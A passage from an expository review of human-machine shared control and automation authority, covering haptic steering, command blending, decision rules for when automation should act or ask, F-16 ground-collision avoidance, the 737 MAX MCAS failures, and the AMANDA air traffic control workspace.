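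When the machine is right, this arrangement works fairly well. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, cite earlier studies in which it improved lane keeping and reduced workload. Mulder and Abbink tested it in evasive manoeuvres, and *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises their results: with 1.4 seconds before contact, the hit rate was 15.2% with haptic shared control and 21.2% with manual steering. *Buzz Buzz* also describes a 2010 study by Tsoi and colleagues in which drivers with this kind of support at first had to turn the wheel harder to change lanes, but then kept to the lane better.

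However, the forces carry little information. A driver who feels a pull to the right knows which way the machine is steering, but not whether it has detected a cyclist, misread a road marking or chosen a different gap in the traffic. Vreugdenhil's *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* attributes many of the conflicts between drivers and haptic support to this lack of information, and investigates adding visual feedback.

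### Blending two commands

A computer can also combine the two commands itself. This is common with wheelchairs and remotely operated robots, where an operator moves a joystick and a planning program calculates its own command. The usual formula is

*u* = *αu*h + (1 − *α*)*u*m,

where *u*h is the person's command, *u*m is the machine's, and *α* is the person's share of control. In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), for example, *α* is always 0.5, so the operator's joypad and the obstacle-avoidance program count equally. Unlike a driver with a haptic wheel, the operator of such a robot can't gain a larger share by gripping harder.

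Blending can turn two good decisions into a bad one. Suppose a robot is heading straight for a post. The person steers left, which counts as +0.5, and the machine steers right, at −0.5. Either would avoid the post, but with equal weights the result is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0,

and the robot drives straight into it.

Changing the weights doesn't help much. With these two commands, *u* is *α* − 0.5. If the robot has to steer by at least 0.3 in either direction to miss the post, it hits the post whenever *α* is between 0.2 and 0.8. At exactly 0.8, it barely passes on the left, and the machine has only brought it closer to the post. At 0.2 or below, it passes on the right, and the machine has overruled a safe choice. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, describes the same dilemma and argues that no rule of thumb for setting the weights resolves it.

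Some designers add a collision guard, which ignores unsafe commands from the person. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) illustrates the advantage with a driver who has been texting, looks up, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. Blending produces a dangerous path without the guard, but the car continues safely with it. When the same car has to merge into heavy traffic, however, the planner can't find a route it rates as safe enough, so the guard overrides the driver every time and the car doesn't move.

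### Planning together

The robot hits the post because the machine settles on one path before taking the person's choice into account. Trautman proposes that it should keep several possible paths and choose among them by how safe and efficient each is and how well it agrees with what the person seems to want. A simplified version multiplies the machine's own rating of a path, *β*, by a measure of agreement:

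score = *β* × exp(−(*h* − *f*)²/2*γ*).

Here *h* is the person's command, *f* is the command for the path under consideration, and *γ* sets how far the machine may depart from the person's wishes. Suppose the machine rates the path to the right of the post at 0.6 and the path to the left at 0.4, and *γ* is 0.25. The person steers left, at +0.5. The command for the path to the right differs from the person's by 1, so that path scores 0.6 × exp(−2), or about 0.08. The command for the path to the left matches the person's, so that path scores 0.4. The machine therefore helps the person go left, although it would have gone right by itself.

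Trautman proves that ordinary blending is a special case of this method and is the best choice when the person and the machine each have only one candidate path. If either has several, blending is in general worse. The method can also help when the person's command is unsafe, because it rates paths through the obstacle near zero and looks for a safe path close to the one the person chose. The argument is mathematical, and Trautman reports no experiments. It also assumes that the machine has detected the obstacle.

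### Guessing the goal

The machine has to estimate what the person wants from incomplete evidence, such as the first movements of a joystick. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a monkey steered a robot towards a target through a brain-machine interface, which turns brain activity into commands. When an obstacle was in the way, the decoded commands often kept pointing into it, and the robot stalled. Shared control reduced these failures by inferring the target, smoothing the commands and guiding the robot around the obstacle.

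It also created a new kind of failure, in which the robot got stuck at a distractor, an object that was not the target. This happened when the monkey first steered towards the distractor and corrected course only when the robot was near it. By then the system had such high confidence that the distractor was the goal that it didn't respond enough to the correction. The monkey caused the other remaining failures, either by never correcting a wrong start or by not steering back after passing the obstacle.

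A machine that is very confident in the wrong target can need several corrections before it changes its estimate. Suppose it assigns the distractor 99 times the probability of the true target, and each corrective movement is four times as likely if the person wants the true target as it is if they want the distractor. The odds for the distractor fall from 99 to about 25 after one correction, then to about 6 and 1.5, and drop below 1 only after the fourth. If the odds had started at 1.5, one correction would have been enough. A designer can shorten this delay by capping the machine's confidence, but the machine will then help less when its guess is right.

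### When the machine is wrong

If the machine fails to detect an obstacle, the person has to work against the machine to avoid it. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) simulated a driver avoiding an obstacle that the automation had missed. Giving the automation more weight made the car worse at avoiding the obstacle and required more effort from the driver. A simulated driver who didn't account for the automation's influence did even worse.

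George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 people in a similar position. They sat at a motorised steering wheel in a virtual-reality simulator and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. The car kept to 50 km/h, so they controlled only the steering. In each of eight automated runs, the machine at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the rider.

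Each person did four of these runs with haptic shared control and the other four trading control with the machine. In those four, the machine stopped steering as soon as the driver turned the wheel with more than a very light force (0.2 newton-metres). It gradually took over again once the driver had stayed below that force for more than a second.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results varied overall.

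| Measure | Haptic shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time after the machine's error | Shorter by 1.33 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer by 0.35 |
| Strongest force by the driver | Lower by 0.57 |
| Average conflict between the two forces | No significant difference |

These results favour sharing the wheel, but the reaction times aren't quite comparable. With traded control, a reaction began when the driver took over, whereas with haptic shared control it began when the driver's force first opposed the machine's by more than a threshold. A driver who was just holding the wheel firmly might have passed that threshold as soon as the machine began to turn it. The longer time to collision is better evidence of a safety benefit, though the difference was much smaller.

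Trading control didn't reduce the conflict between the forces, which is perhaps surprising, since the machine was supposed to stop as soon as the driver intervened. One reason may be that it kept starting again. Several drivers complained about having to readjust after abrupt changes of control.

Drivers were less likely to feel that the car understood them in runs where the forces conflicted more. But the machine never adapted to any of them, because it followed a recorded path. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the forces could make drivers feel understood even by a machine that can't adapt. That would make driving more pleasant, but it could also be dangerous, because a machine that rarely resists would seem to share the driver's intentions until it steered the wrong way.

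The drivers were all aged 23 to 36, they knew the machine might fail, and it failed in every automated run. People who had driven for months without a failure would probably react more slowly. George and colleagues also kept both kinds of control simple, so the experiment doesn't show how the best current systems compare.

### Changing who leads

Neither a fixed weight nor a fixed leader suits every situation, so some systems let the roles change during the task. Inga and colleagues note that researchers used to give the person the lead at all times, which works badly when the machine has more information. Two people carrying a table change roles easily, partly because each feels the other push, pull or yield. One leads through the doorway, and the other takes over when the first can't see the stairs.

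*Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) describes a steering system that imitates this exchange. In its simulations, a driver and a machine both have to avoid an obstacle. The machine yields if the driver's command is strong enough; otherwise, it takes the lead and steers around the obstacle.

A strong command isn't always a good one. If a startled driver jerks the wheel, a machine that yields to strong commands will yield when it shouldn't. But a machine that doesn't yield is no safer if the machine is wrong, as happened on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft when faulty sensor data led software to push the nose down repeatedly. Force is useful evidence of how much a person wants something, but a system also needs independent evidence of whether the person or the machine is right.

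Changing roles can also annoy people even when it works. In *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018), the machine's share of control grew as a remotely operated robot approached its goal. Operators felt in control but found it frustrating to reach the goal, probably because the machine took over just as they were trying to finish. They disagreed about whether the machine's involvement helped or hindered them. One proposed remedy was to base the machine's share only on the distances to the goal and the nearest obstacle.

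### Hidden conflicts and felt conflicts

When a controller and a machine handle separate aircraft, they can work independently for minutes at a time, which is the main attraction of a parallel system. But the controller can't feel when their plans conflict. Two plans can be incompatible long before anything looks wrong on the radar screen, so to catch the conflict early, someone has to be looking at the right pair of aircraft or a program has to point it out. A driver who shares a steering wheel with a machine feels a conflict almost at once. Sharing the wheel may make driving safer, but the driver can't do something else while the machine does its part, because they don't have separate parts.

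The warnings in de Rooij's second trial were meant to make hidden conflicts visible. Controllers generally appreciated them, but some wanted to silence warnings they had already judged unimportant, and the machine sometimes removed pairs that a controller had added to the list and still wanted to watch. The "nudge" that several controllers asked for would add something like the driver's push on the wheel. Controllers who had to nudge the machine for every other flight would be supervising it again, but occasional nudges would preserve most of the independence.

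## When may the machine act without being asked?

De Rooij proposes that the machine solve straightforward conflicts by itself, but the proposal leaves open how sure the machine must be before it acts and when it should ask the controller first. The best-known rule for such choices comes from office software. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the probability, it filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

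### Acting, asking or waiting

Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: the machine acts or doesn't, and the user wants the action or doesn't. The rule then balances two costs, much like the earlier calculation for allocating flights. *C*F is what the user loses if the machine acts needlessly, and *C*M is what the user loses if it fails to act when it should. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the machine should act if

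*p* > *C*F/(*C*F + *C*M).

If a missed action does 19 times as much harm as a needless one, the machine should act when the probability that action is needed is above 1/20, or 5%. A machine that follows this rule may be wrong most of the times it acts.

The harm done by an unwanted or missed action depends on the situation. Interrupting someone who is concentrating on another task does more harm, which raises the threshold for acting. Missing an action when the user is in a hurry also does more harm, which lowers the threshold. LookOut came with default values for these harms, but users could change them or set the thresholds directly.

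The machine's third option is to ask the user. Asking usually does less harm than a needless action, but it is worse than doing what the user wanted. The table gives invented penalties for the three options.

| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 1 |
| Ask | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wait | 19 | 0 |

With these costs, the machine should wait if the probability is below 1.1%, ask if it is between 1.1% and 44%, and act only above 44%. Without the option to ask, it would act above 5%.

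Asking helps much less if an answer takes too long. Suppose the delay raises the loss from asking, when the user wants the action, from 1 to 15. The machine should then ask only if the probability that the user wants the action is between 4.8% and 5.1%, so in practice it has to choose between acting and waiting. A machine that finds a conflict between two aircraft eight minutes ahead can ask the controller what to do, but it probably can't if it finds the conflict only a minute ahead.

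The machine can also announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless someone cancels. Muthusamy, Unuvar and colleagues (2020), in *Do's and Don'ts for Human and Digital Worker Integration*, suggest this for office automation to balance help with oversight. This approach avoids a long wait for an answer, but the machine can't tell whether a silent person agrees or hasn't noticed the message.

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reports a computer simulation of a nuclear plant crew dealing with a ruptured steam generator tube. The expected time to finish the procedure was shortest when the computer acted unless an operator vetoed it, while workload was lowest when the computer acted first and informed the operator afterwards. The better choice therefore depends on whether the crew is short of time or overloaded.

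### When the machine is too sure

The rule works only if the probabilities are about right. Suppose a machine estimates a 10% chance that its help is needed in each of a thousand cases, but the true figure is 1%. If a needless action does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 19, a machine following the rule acts every time. Its 990 needless actions do 990 units of harm, about five times the 190 units that ten missed actions would have done if it had never acted.

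Overconfidence also stops a machine from asking for help. Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar (2021), in *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework*, describe robots that ask a person for help when a measure of their own confidence drops. But a robot that scans with a laser may miss a transparent obstacle and stay confident, so Sidaoui and colleagues also let the person step in at any time. In their experiments, this cut mapping time by about half. On jigsaw puzzles, it did better than either a fully automatic program or one that got help only when it asked.

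These results support letting both sides start an exchange, but they depend on a person who is ready to help and knows what the robot can't do. That is a lot to assume of someone busy with twelve flights of their own.

### When there is no time to ask

Aviation usually follows the principle that the person keeps final authority over automation. Inagaki accepts this as a reasonable starting point but denies that it holds in every situation. Part of the argument comes from the engineer William Rouse, who pointed out in 1988 that people need help most when they can least spare the attention to ask for it.

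Laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews give this some support. In one, people who had to switch on the automation themselves benefited less from it when their workload could change abruptly. In another, tired people were less likely to switch it on even when they were supposed to. But other experiments favoured leaving the choice to the person, or found a slight disadvantage when the computer made it. Together, the experiments don't settle who should decide in general, so Inagaki turns to a mathematical analysis of one decision.

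An aircraft is accelerating down the runway when an alert signals an engine failure. The standard rule is to abort the takeoff if the aircraft is below a speed called V1. At or above V1, the crew should continue the takeoff on the remaining power and come back to land. The pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to stop. At 140 knots, the aircraft travels about 70 metres every second.

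Inagaki's model compares the expected losses when the pilot decides and when a computer does. It makes three assumptions:

- The sensor can give a false alert.
- The pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms.
- Wrong and late decisions both have costs, which vary with the circumstances.

Whether the pilot or the computer should decide depends on the aircraft's speed. Far below V1, the pilot should decide, because there is still time to find out whether the alert is real. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate, because a decision to stop that would have been right a second earlier may now send the aircraft off the end of the runway. At speeds in between, it depends on the situation. Near V1, the computer may be the better choice simply because it doesn't hesitate, even if its judgement is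 no better than the pilot's.

A designer could instead try to help the pilot decide faster. An "engine failure" alert means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it when there is little time. Inagaki suggests also displaying the word "Go" or "Abort". In an experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could shift between the person and the computer.

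This is a good argument against the claim that a person should always decide. It is a weaker argument for installing the computer in real aircraft, because the result depends on how often the sensor gives false alerts and how often pilots hesitate.

### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

The US Air Force has given a machine this kind of authority in its F-16 fighters. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain, and a disoriented pilot may not realise the aircraft is descending.

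Engineers first tried warnings. The F-16 had six warning systems over the years, but its accident rate per flight hour didn't change, program manager Amy Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots found the warnings came too early, so they ignored them or switched them off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service in 2014, takes control. It works in four steps:

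1. It locates the aircraft by satellite and inertial navigation and finds the highest terrain ahead on a stored map.
2. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up now.
3. When that path is about to touch the terrain, it warns the pilot with a sound and with arrows that converge on the display.
4. If the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

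Acting late solves most of the problem of guessing what the pilot wants. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, so a dive alone is poor evidence that something is wrong. But test pilots who flew many kinds of dives didn't want to come within about 1.5 seconds of impact. The designers therefore set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. By then almost no pilot in control of the aircraft would still be diving on purpose, so the pilot almost certainly needs help.

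In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that endangers aircraft or disrupts missions would kill people or be switched off. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) specifies, as part of the first requirement, that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft's structure or make the aircraft uncontrollable.

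The developers tested the system on 103 flights, and it pulled the aircraft up 1,670 times without a failure. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop it, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. These cases are fairly convincing because each aircraft was within about a second of the point where nothing could have saved it. The Air Force Research Laboratory, also a developer of the system, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of such deaths.

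Pilots still have some control during a recovery, and they can disable the system. The first pilot it saved also pulled back on the stick, reached seven times the force of gravity and recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have by itself. An early test team let pilots override the system at any time because pilots insisted on final authority. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, reports that long testing and talks with other test pilots changed the team's attitude. Skoog, a member of the test community, told AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* that ordinary pilots' initial resistance had completely reversed within weeks of the system's introduction.

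A related system prevents collisions between two fighters. Both aircraft could dodge in the same direction, so they exchange data continuously and agree on a pair of manoeuvres before either one moves. The engineers also had to make sure that an aircraft pulling up to avoid the ground wouldn't fly into another's path.

Extending ground-collision avoidance to light aircraft is harder to justify from the existing evidence. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few needless activations in 53 flights with an experimental version, but those flights totalled only 61.3 hours, far too little to show how often the system might cause an accident.

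Air traffic control has no equally clear gap between what competent people do and what is dangerous. A controller who hasn't acted on a conflict five minutes away may have forgotten it or may be waiting for a better moment. If the machine waits until any controller would have acted, it will probably need a sharper manoeuvre, and the aircraft may already have lost the five nautical miles of separation.

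### Braking for the driver

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare warnings with automatic action when the machine's sensing is imperfect. In their main example, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver hasn't braked. The machine has to detect the danger and also detect that the driver isn't reacting. If it brakes automatically, the chance of preventing the accident is

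*P*(detects danger) × *P*(detects that the driver isn't braking).

A warning adds a third factor, the probability that the driver responds in time. With invented values of 95%, 98% and 70%, automatic braking prevents 93% of the accidents and a warning prevents 65%. In this model, a warning can never prevent more accidents than braking, because the third factor can't exceed 100%.

In a 2017 study of real crashes, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with only a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars without one. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. Owners who chose this equipment may also have been more careful drivers, so the equipment may not account for the whole reduction.

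False alarms are equally likely with both designs, but a needless warning only annoys the driver, while needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. False alarms are hard to avoid because safe situations are far more common than dangerous ones. Suppose that one in 10,000 situations where the driver is not braking is dangerous. If the machine detects 95% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe situations, it will brake needlessly about ten times for each real emergency, and about 9% of its braking will be needed.

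If failing to brake does 19 times as much harm as braking needlessly, that probability is above the 5% threshold, so the machine should brake. But drivers who experience ten needless brakings may turn the system off. If that risk doubles the harm of each needless braking, the threshold rises to 9.5% and the machine should no longer brake on this evidence. The calculation should therefore include the harm from lost trust, even though it is hard to measure.

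A machine can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but this is much easier if it can act by itself. A warning has to leave the driver time to respond, so it has to come earlier, when the evidence is weaker.

#### Helping or blocking

Inagaki and Sheridan's second example is a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind. Here the machine would block an action instead of taking one the driver had missed. It can ignore the driver's steering for a while, which they call hard protection, or it can stiffen the wheel but still let a determined driver turn it. Hard protection prevents the most accidents in the model, but it also blocks safe lane changes when the machine is wrong.

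Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested both situations in a driving simulator. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. The machine in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers can't have been objecting to its errors. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does something they have missed but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

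A 1995 accident near Cali, Colombia, shows how a machine might help without blocking anything the pilots do. The pilots of a Boeing 757 received a terrain warning and applied full thrust to climb, but they had left the speed brakes extended from their earlier descent, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the computer should have been able to retract the brakes, since it is hard to imagine anyone wanting full thrust and speed brakes at the same time. The pilots had given unusually clear evidence that they wanted to climb by applying full thrust.

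Controllers would probably feel the same difference. A machine that descends its own flight early to resolve a mixed conflict gives the controller needed help, but one that blocks the controller's clearance overrules their decision.

### One faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it to keep the aircraft's handling acceptable when the nose was very high. The original version relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave false readings soon after takeoff, and MCAS pushed down the noses of two aircraft that were climbing normally. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

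A false reading from one sensor would have been less dangerous if MCAS had acted only once. MCAS stopped when the pilots corrected the nose with the switches on their control columns, but it started again a few seconds later because the sensor still showed the nose too high. Repeated readings from one broken sensor are no better evidence than a single reading, yet they kept triggering MCAS. On the first of the two flights, the crew countered it more than twenty times before they lost control.

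Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, use these crashes to argue that automation must always defer to people. However, the pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut the electric power to the stabiliser. To use them in time, the crew had to recognise the problem amid several conflicting alarms. The second crew did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand.

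The table compares the three systems. The figures for the F-16 come from Air & Space Forces Magazine.

| | F-16 ground avoidance | Automatic emergency braking | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left for a person to act | 0.25 to 0.8 seconds | Often a second or two | Minutes, since the aircraft was in no danger until MCAS acted |
| Evidence | Position, predicted path and terrain map | Distance and speed of the car ahead, and whether the driver is braking | One angle sensor |
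| Limit on the action | One pull-up, then control returns to the pilot | One stop | None on the number of repetitions |
| How the person can override it | Add force or disable it | Usually by steering or accelerating | Correct it each time, or identify the fault and cut the power |

MCAS was worst in every row. It acted on the weakest evidence when there was the least need to hurry, and its action could build up until the pilots couldn't reverse it. The corrected version, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never so strongly that the pilots can't counter it by pulling on the control column.

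Jalaeian and colleagues also recommend the least assertive intervention that will work, on a scale from showing nothing to taking over. That advice fits all three systems better than a rule that the machine must always defer, since an unconscious F-16 pilot, for example, can't give instructions.

### When either side can take over

A takeover is simplest when it happens once and ends quickly. In some robots, the operator and a program can each switch who is driving at any moment, and each can undo the other's changes.

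Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, tested a robot that could either follow an operator's joystick or navigate by itself in tasks modelled on disaster response. The operator could switch between the two modes, and so could a program that compared the robot's progress with what an expert would have achieved. In a simulated arena, operators did better at navigation and at a second, mentally demanding task, and had a lower workload, when the program could also switch modes than when only they could.

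A trial with a real robot was less encouraging, because the operator and the program came into conflict over who should drive. The program could detect poor progress, but when the robot had nearly stopped, it could not distinguish an operator who was struggling from one who was deliberately taking a careful look at something.

Such conflicts can be fatal in aircraft. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, then tried to land anyway. According to Inagaki, the autopilot treated the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger climb command. The pilot pushed harder, the autopilot kept countering, and the aircraft crashed.

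Frequent switching is harmful even when the person and the machine aren't competing for control. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted people's performance. A simple safeguard is to give the person's latest choice priority for a fixed period. If an operator takes back the robot, the program could only suggest a change for the next minute, unless a collision is imminent. This would keep the two from competing for control, but it would leave an operator who is having difficulty without help for up to a minute.

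### Assistants that speak up unprompted

Proactive AI assistants, which offer help or begin work without a request, raise Horvitz's original problem again. Their mistakes usually do much less harm than mistakes in an aircraft, but an assistant can make dozens in a day, and each one takes some of the user's attention.

Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, compared three versions of a programming assistant with 18 participants. The first responded only to requests. The second also started conversations, based on what the programmer was doing in the editor. The third did the same, but also showed where in the code it was working and kept its messages next to the relevant lines. Proactive help made programmers more efficient than help they had to ask for, but it also disrupted their work. The version that showed where it was working caused less disruption.

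Timing seems to matter a lot. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo and colleagues followed 15 professional developers for five days. The developers engaged with about half of the suggestions that appeared just after they committed code (saved a finished change to the project). They dismissed most that appeared mid-task, such as right after they had declined an edit. The developers may have had more use for a review after a commit, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

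Horvitz had similarly found that email users wanted to read a message before LookOut offered to schedule anything, and that the time they wanted grew with the length of the message, up to a limit. LookOut could learn this delay for each user by recording how long they read before opening the calendar themselves. A programming assistant could likewise learn when a developer tends to ask for help.

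Both programming studies were small, and neither shows whether people who get unprompted help for months write better software or learn less from their own mistakes. Better models may make more useful suggestions, but a correct suggestion can still break someone's concentration.

An assistant can also limit the damage by doing less when it is unsure. If LookOut could tell that an email was about a meeting next week but couldn't tell which day, it opened the calendar to that week and left the rest to the user. A programming assistant could likewise mark a suspicious line instead of rewriting the function. The programmer can quickly dismiss a mistaken mark but may not notice a mistaken rewrite until the program fails.

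## What must each know about the other?

A controller and a machine can each handle their own flights well and still disrupt each other's plans. Millot and Lemoine set three conditions for a machine that cooperates with a person: it needs enough know-how to solve problems by itself, the ability to cooperate, and a suitable place in the organisation. Putting the machine in a horizontal structure meets only the last condition. SAINTEX also had the know-how to solve simple conflicts, but it did not take into account the controller's plans for solving them.

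*Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems* (Debernard, Guiost and colleagues, 2009) describes know-how-to-cooperate as managing interference and making the partner's work easier. A machine can manage some interference by keeping its aircraft away from the controller's. To make the controller's work easier, it might have to descend a flight early to free an altitude the controller will soon need, and for that it must have some information about the controller's plans.

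People who work together rely on a common frame of reference, a shared picture of the situation, goals and plans. Debernard and colleagues list five things it can contain: information, problems, strategies, solutions and commands. For example, two aircraft are at 35,000 feet (information) and will come too close in eight minutes (a problem). One should pass behind the other (a strategy) by turning 30 degrees left in two minutes (a solution). The pilot receives a clearance to do so (a command). Two controllers can agree about the problem and still have incompatible strategies, and an ordinary radar screen doesn't show strategies.

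Coworkers don't say all of this aloud. According to Guiost and colleagues, coworkers save time by guessing what the other has in mind, and their guesses are sometimes partly wrong.

### What two controllers tell each other

Hoc and Carlier (2002), in *Role of a Common Frame of Reference in Cognitive Cooperation*, put two radar controllers in charge of heavy traffic in a single simulated sector, an artificial arrangement meant to show what a machine would have to do in place of one of them. They analysed what the controllers said to each other and concluded that building and updating the common frame was a crucial part of their cooperation. The frame also helped the controllers detect and resolve interference implicitly. For instance, a controller who has heard that the other will turn a flight left can keep that airspace clear without either of them mentioning a conflict.

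This implies that a machine partner has to contribute to the common frame and keep up with what the controller adds to it, as well as solve its share of the conflicts.

Before they built their support tool, the engineers who designed AMANDA ran a similar experiment with professional controllers from the Bordeaux control centre. Six teams each had one coordinating controller and two executive controllers. Each executive controller had a fixed set of aircraft and couldn't give instructions to the other's. This divided the traffic much as a parallel system does, but with a second person in place of the machine.

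Debernard and colleagues sorted the remarks that the two executive controllers made to each other. Controllers volunteered something in 58% of the remarks and asked for something in only 15%. A machine that only answers questions would therefore leave out the most common kind of message. Very short remarks could be enough to share both a problem and a strategy. In one exchange, a controller told the other to look at two aircraft, and ten seconds later the second controller replied that one aircraft should turn behind the other.

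When the two controllers understood the situation differently, one imposed a view in 58% of cases and accepted the other's view in 19%. They negotiated in the remaining 23%, mostly about strategy. Negotiation takes time, so it makes sense that busy controllers saved it for decisions with the most room for disagreement.

Timing also mattered. Debernard and colleagues compared two teams by dividing the period around each conflict into five-minute blocks. One team exchanged a lot of information early and had very little interference to resolve later. The other said little in the first two blocks and had to resolve interference when the conflict was already close. Early talk may help because a plan is easier to change before anyone has begun to carry it out, but this comparison doesn't prove that it does, since the quieter team may have been struggling for other reasons.

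### AMANDA's common workspace

AMANDA puts the common frame on a screen, which its designers call a common workspace. A conflict goes through these steps:

1. A controller groups the aircraft involved into a "cluster". The cluster stays in a separate column until the controller is sure of the diagnosis and publishes it.
2. A controller enters a strategy, such as turning one aircraft behind another, without giving a time or an angle.
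3. The machine, named STAR, calculates a range of paths that fit the strategy. It chooses one according to the controllers' preferences, the distance between the aircraft, and the number and size of the changes.
4. STAR displays the path with timed instructions, such as a 30-degree left turn at 22:35. If the new path would create a conflict with another aircraft, STAR adds that aircraft to the cluster.
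5. The controllers accept the solution, change it, or add constraints and let STAR try again. They can also tell STAR to disregard an aircraft that they will handle themselves.
6. If the executive controller delegates the solution, STAR checks again for conflicts and sends the instructions at the right times.

The screen shows each cluster on the radar image, with its aircraft in colour and all others in grey. The designers chose this after an experiment with seven pairs of controllers, so that a controller could concentrate on one problem while still seeing the rest of the traffic.

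The Bordeaux experiment suggests why the designers left strategy to people. The controllers negotiated mostly about strategy, and in 2009 Debernard and colleagues considered it very difficult to build a machine that could really negotiate. This reason is weaker now that language models have made it much easier for a machine to explain a choice in words. But a controller handling twenty flights may not have time for the discussion.

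Reserving strategy for people also moved AMANDA back towards a hierarchy. STAR can complete the controllers' picture of a conflict, but it can't open a cluster, so it can't help with a conflict that nobody has noticed.

#### Did the workspace help?

Three pairs of professional controllers tested AMANDA for two days each, with twice the usual number of aircraft. Each pair worked three 45-minute scenarios under different arrangements:

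- **STAR off:** the controllers had only the common workspace.
- **Coordinating controller plans:** the coordinating controller defined the conflicts and chose the strategies. The executive controller decided what to do with STAR's solutions.
- **Executive controller plans:** the coordinating controller defined the conflicts, but the executive controller chose the strategies as well as deciding what to delegate.

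Controllers reported a significantly higher workload when the executive controller planned than when STAR was off. No other workload difference was significant, so the ratings don't show that STAR reduced anyone's workload. Guiost and colleagues nevertheless report that delegation and shared information reduced workload, and the controllers' recorded actions partly support this. When the coordinating controller planned, the two controllers took far fewer actions on the aircraft. But the executive controller was about as active overall as without STAR, because managing the workspace replaced sending clearances.

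The controllers created at least one cluster in the workspace for 93% of the conflicts. With STAR on, they gave 75% of the clusters a strategy or a timed instruction. They delegated 63% of those clusters to STAR, but only 24% of the delegated clusters completely. STAR therefore handled only about 11% of clusters from the first instruction to the last.

In many of the other cases, STAR turned an aircraft away from the conflict and the executive controller then sent it back towards its route sooner than STAR would have. STAR would have waited longer because it kept aircraft 12 nautical miles apart, twice what Debernard and colleagues give as the standard. The same margin probably explains why aircraft used 1–2% less fuel in most cases when STAR was off. Debernard and colleagues take the early returns as a sign that the controllers were monitoring the conflicts properly. That is good for safety,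 but it means delegating a conflict didn't free the controller from watching it.

The trial had too few controllers for firm conclusions. Because no pair worked with ordinary tools alone, it offers some evidence about adding STAR to the workspace but none about the value of the workspace itself. The controllers also found the interface awkward, particularly the number of steps needed to enter a strategy. This matters because the machine can work from the controller's plan only if entering the plan takes less effort than carrying it out.

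### Showing what the machine will do

AMANDA's controllers could predict STAR fairly well because they had chosen its strategy. A more independent machine has to be predictable in some other way. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that all joint activity depends on the participants' ability to predict one another.

The most direct way to let people know what the machine will do is to display its next steps. In the first Delft trial, controllers took flights back from the machine to avoid surprises. A display of planned descents might have made this unnecessary.

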